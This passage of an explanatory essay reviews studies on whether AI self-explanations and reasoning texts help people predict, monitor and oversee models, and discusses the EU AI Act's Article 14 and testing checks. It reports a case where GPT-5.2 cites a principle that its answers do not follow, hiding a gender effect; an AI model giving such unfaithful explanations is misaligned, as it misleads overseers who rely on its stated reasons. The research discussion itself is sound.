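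In about 5% to 15% of cases, however, all the predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who took the principle as a rule would have predicted that it would continue again, and would have had no reason to suspect that gender affected the answer.

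The predictors in this study were language models, and people seem to get much less from such explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

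Some of that confidence may have come from seeing the same question twice, but confidence still rose far more than accuracy. When language models made the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those for people, because the models also had to decide whether the answer could be inferred at all. On the questions that people answered, a language model agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for testing people.

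Hong and Roth also asked participants to justify their predictions. Participants did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but some applied the explanation too broadly. Because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that it would judge police officers to be in danger. This example directly shows someone generalizing a stated reason further than the model does, but it is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration.

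Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to use this text to monitor them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps matter. They deleted one sentence at a time from two models' reasoning on school mathematics problems and recorded when a later sentence changed. Eighty people then tried to pick, from four options, the sentence whose removal had caused the change. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Familiarity with AI and time spent thinking had no measurable effect on accuracy.

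The test is somewhat unfair to readers. In one problem about a runner, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice was a filler sentence about breaking the problem down step by step. An earlier sentence gave the distance, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the distance was also in the question. A reader who picked that sentence understood where the number came from and was wrong only about how deleting it would affect the later sentence's wording. The result shows that people can't tell which earlier sentences affect a later one, which is a narrower failure than misunderstanding why the model reached its answer.

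Users' opinions of an explanation don't protect them from the AI's mistakes, because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer makes the answer more convincing too. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people work with an AI system that answered questions about short texts. Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations performed worse. The AI was wrong half the time by design, which favored suspicious participants, so the relationship might be weaker or even reversed with a more accurate system.

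### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Noticing such errors will become part of some people's jobs in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily.

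None of this applies yet. An amendment to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

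Article 14 doesn't prescribe a format for explanations, which is sensible because the best format depends so much on the model. It also sets no test of whether overseers catch errors. A provider might offer an importance chart as an aid to interpretation, but Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that many overseers would confidently misinterpret it. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias may not help much on its own, since the railway participants ignored a flaw they had just been warned about.

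### Training, testing and automatic checks

One could object that the format of explanations matters less than training users, testing the model or adding automatic checks. The apartment experiments come closest to comparing these directly. Hiding the formula helped people catch errors, but so did a short note about unusual apartments, and when people got the note, seeing the formula made little difference.

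The case for training users depends on the kind of training. Ordinary experience with AI didn't help people predict GPT-4o's choices or trace a model's reasoning, and a warning in a video didn't help with the railway images. Mueller proposes more specific training, in which users see many examples from the boundary where a system starts to fail, so that they learn its exceptions as well as its abilities. Smith and Minda's results make this plausible but suggest it would be slow, since people needed nearly 300 trials to get two exceptions mostly right. A developer who updates the model may have to train users again from the start.

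Testing has a stronger claim when the suspected flaw is an irrelevant feature. Someone could replace the backgrounds in a set of railway photographs and count how many decisions change, without relying on anyone to spot a pattern. If the background affects a fraction f of decisions, the chance that at least one of n altered photographs gets a different answer is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of photographs would expose the problem, 60 photographs give a 95% chance of exposing it. Only five of the 59 people who looked at the example images clearly preferred varied backgrounds.

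Some of these checks can run automatically. A program can flag inputs that are unlike the training data, as the note did for the apartments. Mayne and colleagues' method could identify misleading explanations by comparing a model's stated reasons with its answers to similar cases, but a check on average performance doesn't guarantee anything about the next case.

But somebody has to decide what to test. A program can replace backgrounds only after a person has decided that backgrounds shouldn't matter, and a model that passes that test may still rely on the weather or the trespasser's clothes. Explanations can provide ideas for what to test, which is a more modest use than convincing a user that a decision is right. A single-feature explanation may be better suited to this use than to prediction, because it identifies something to change. If the classifier labels the robin "bird" because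 of its wings, covering the wings should affect its output.
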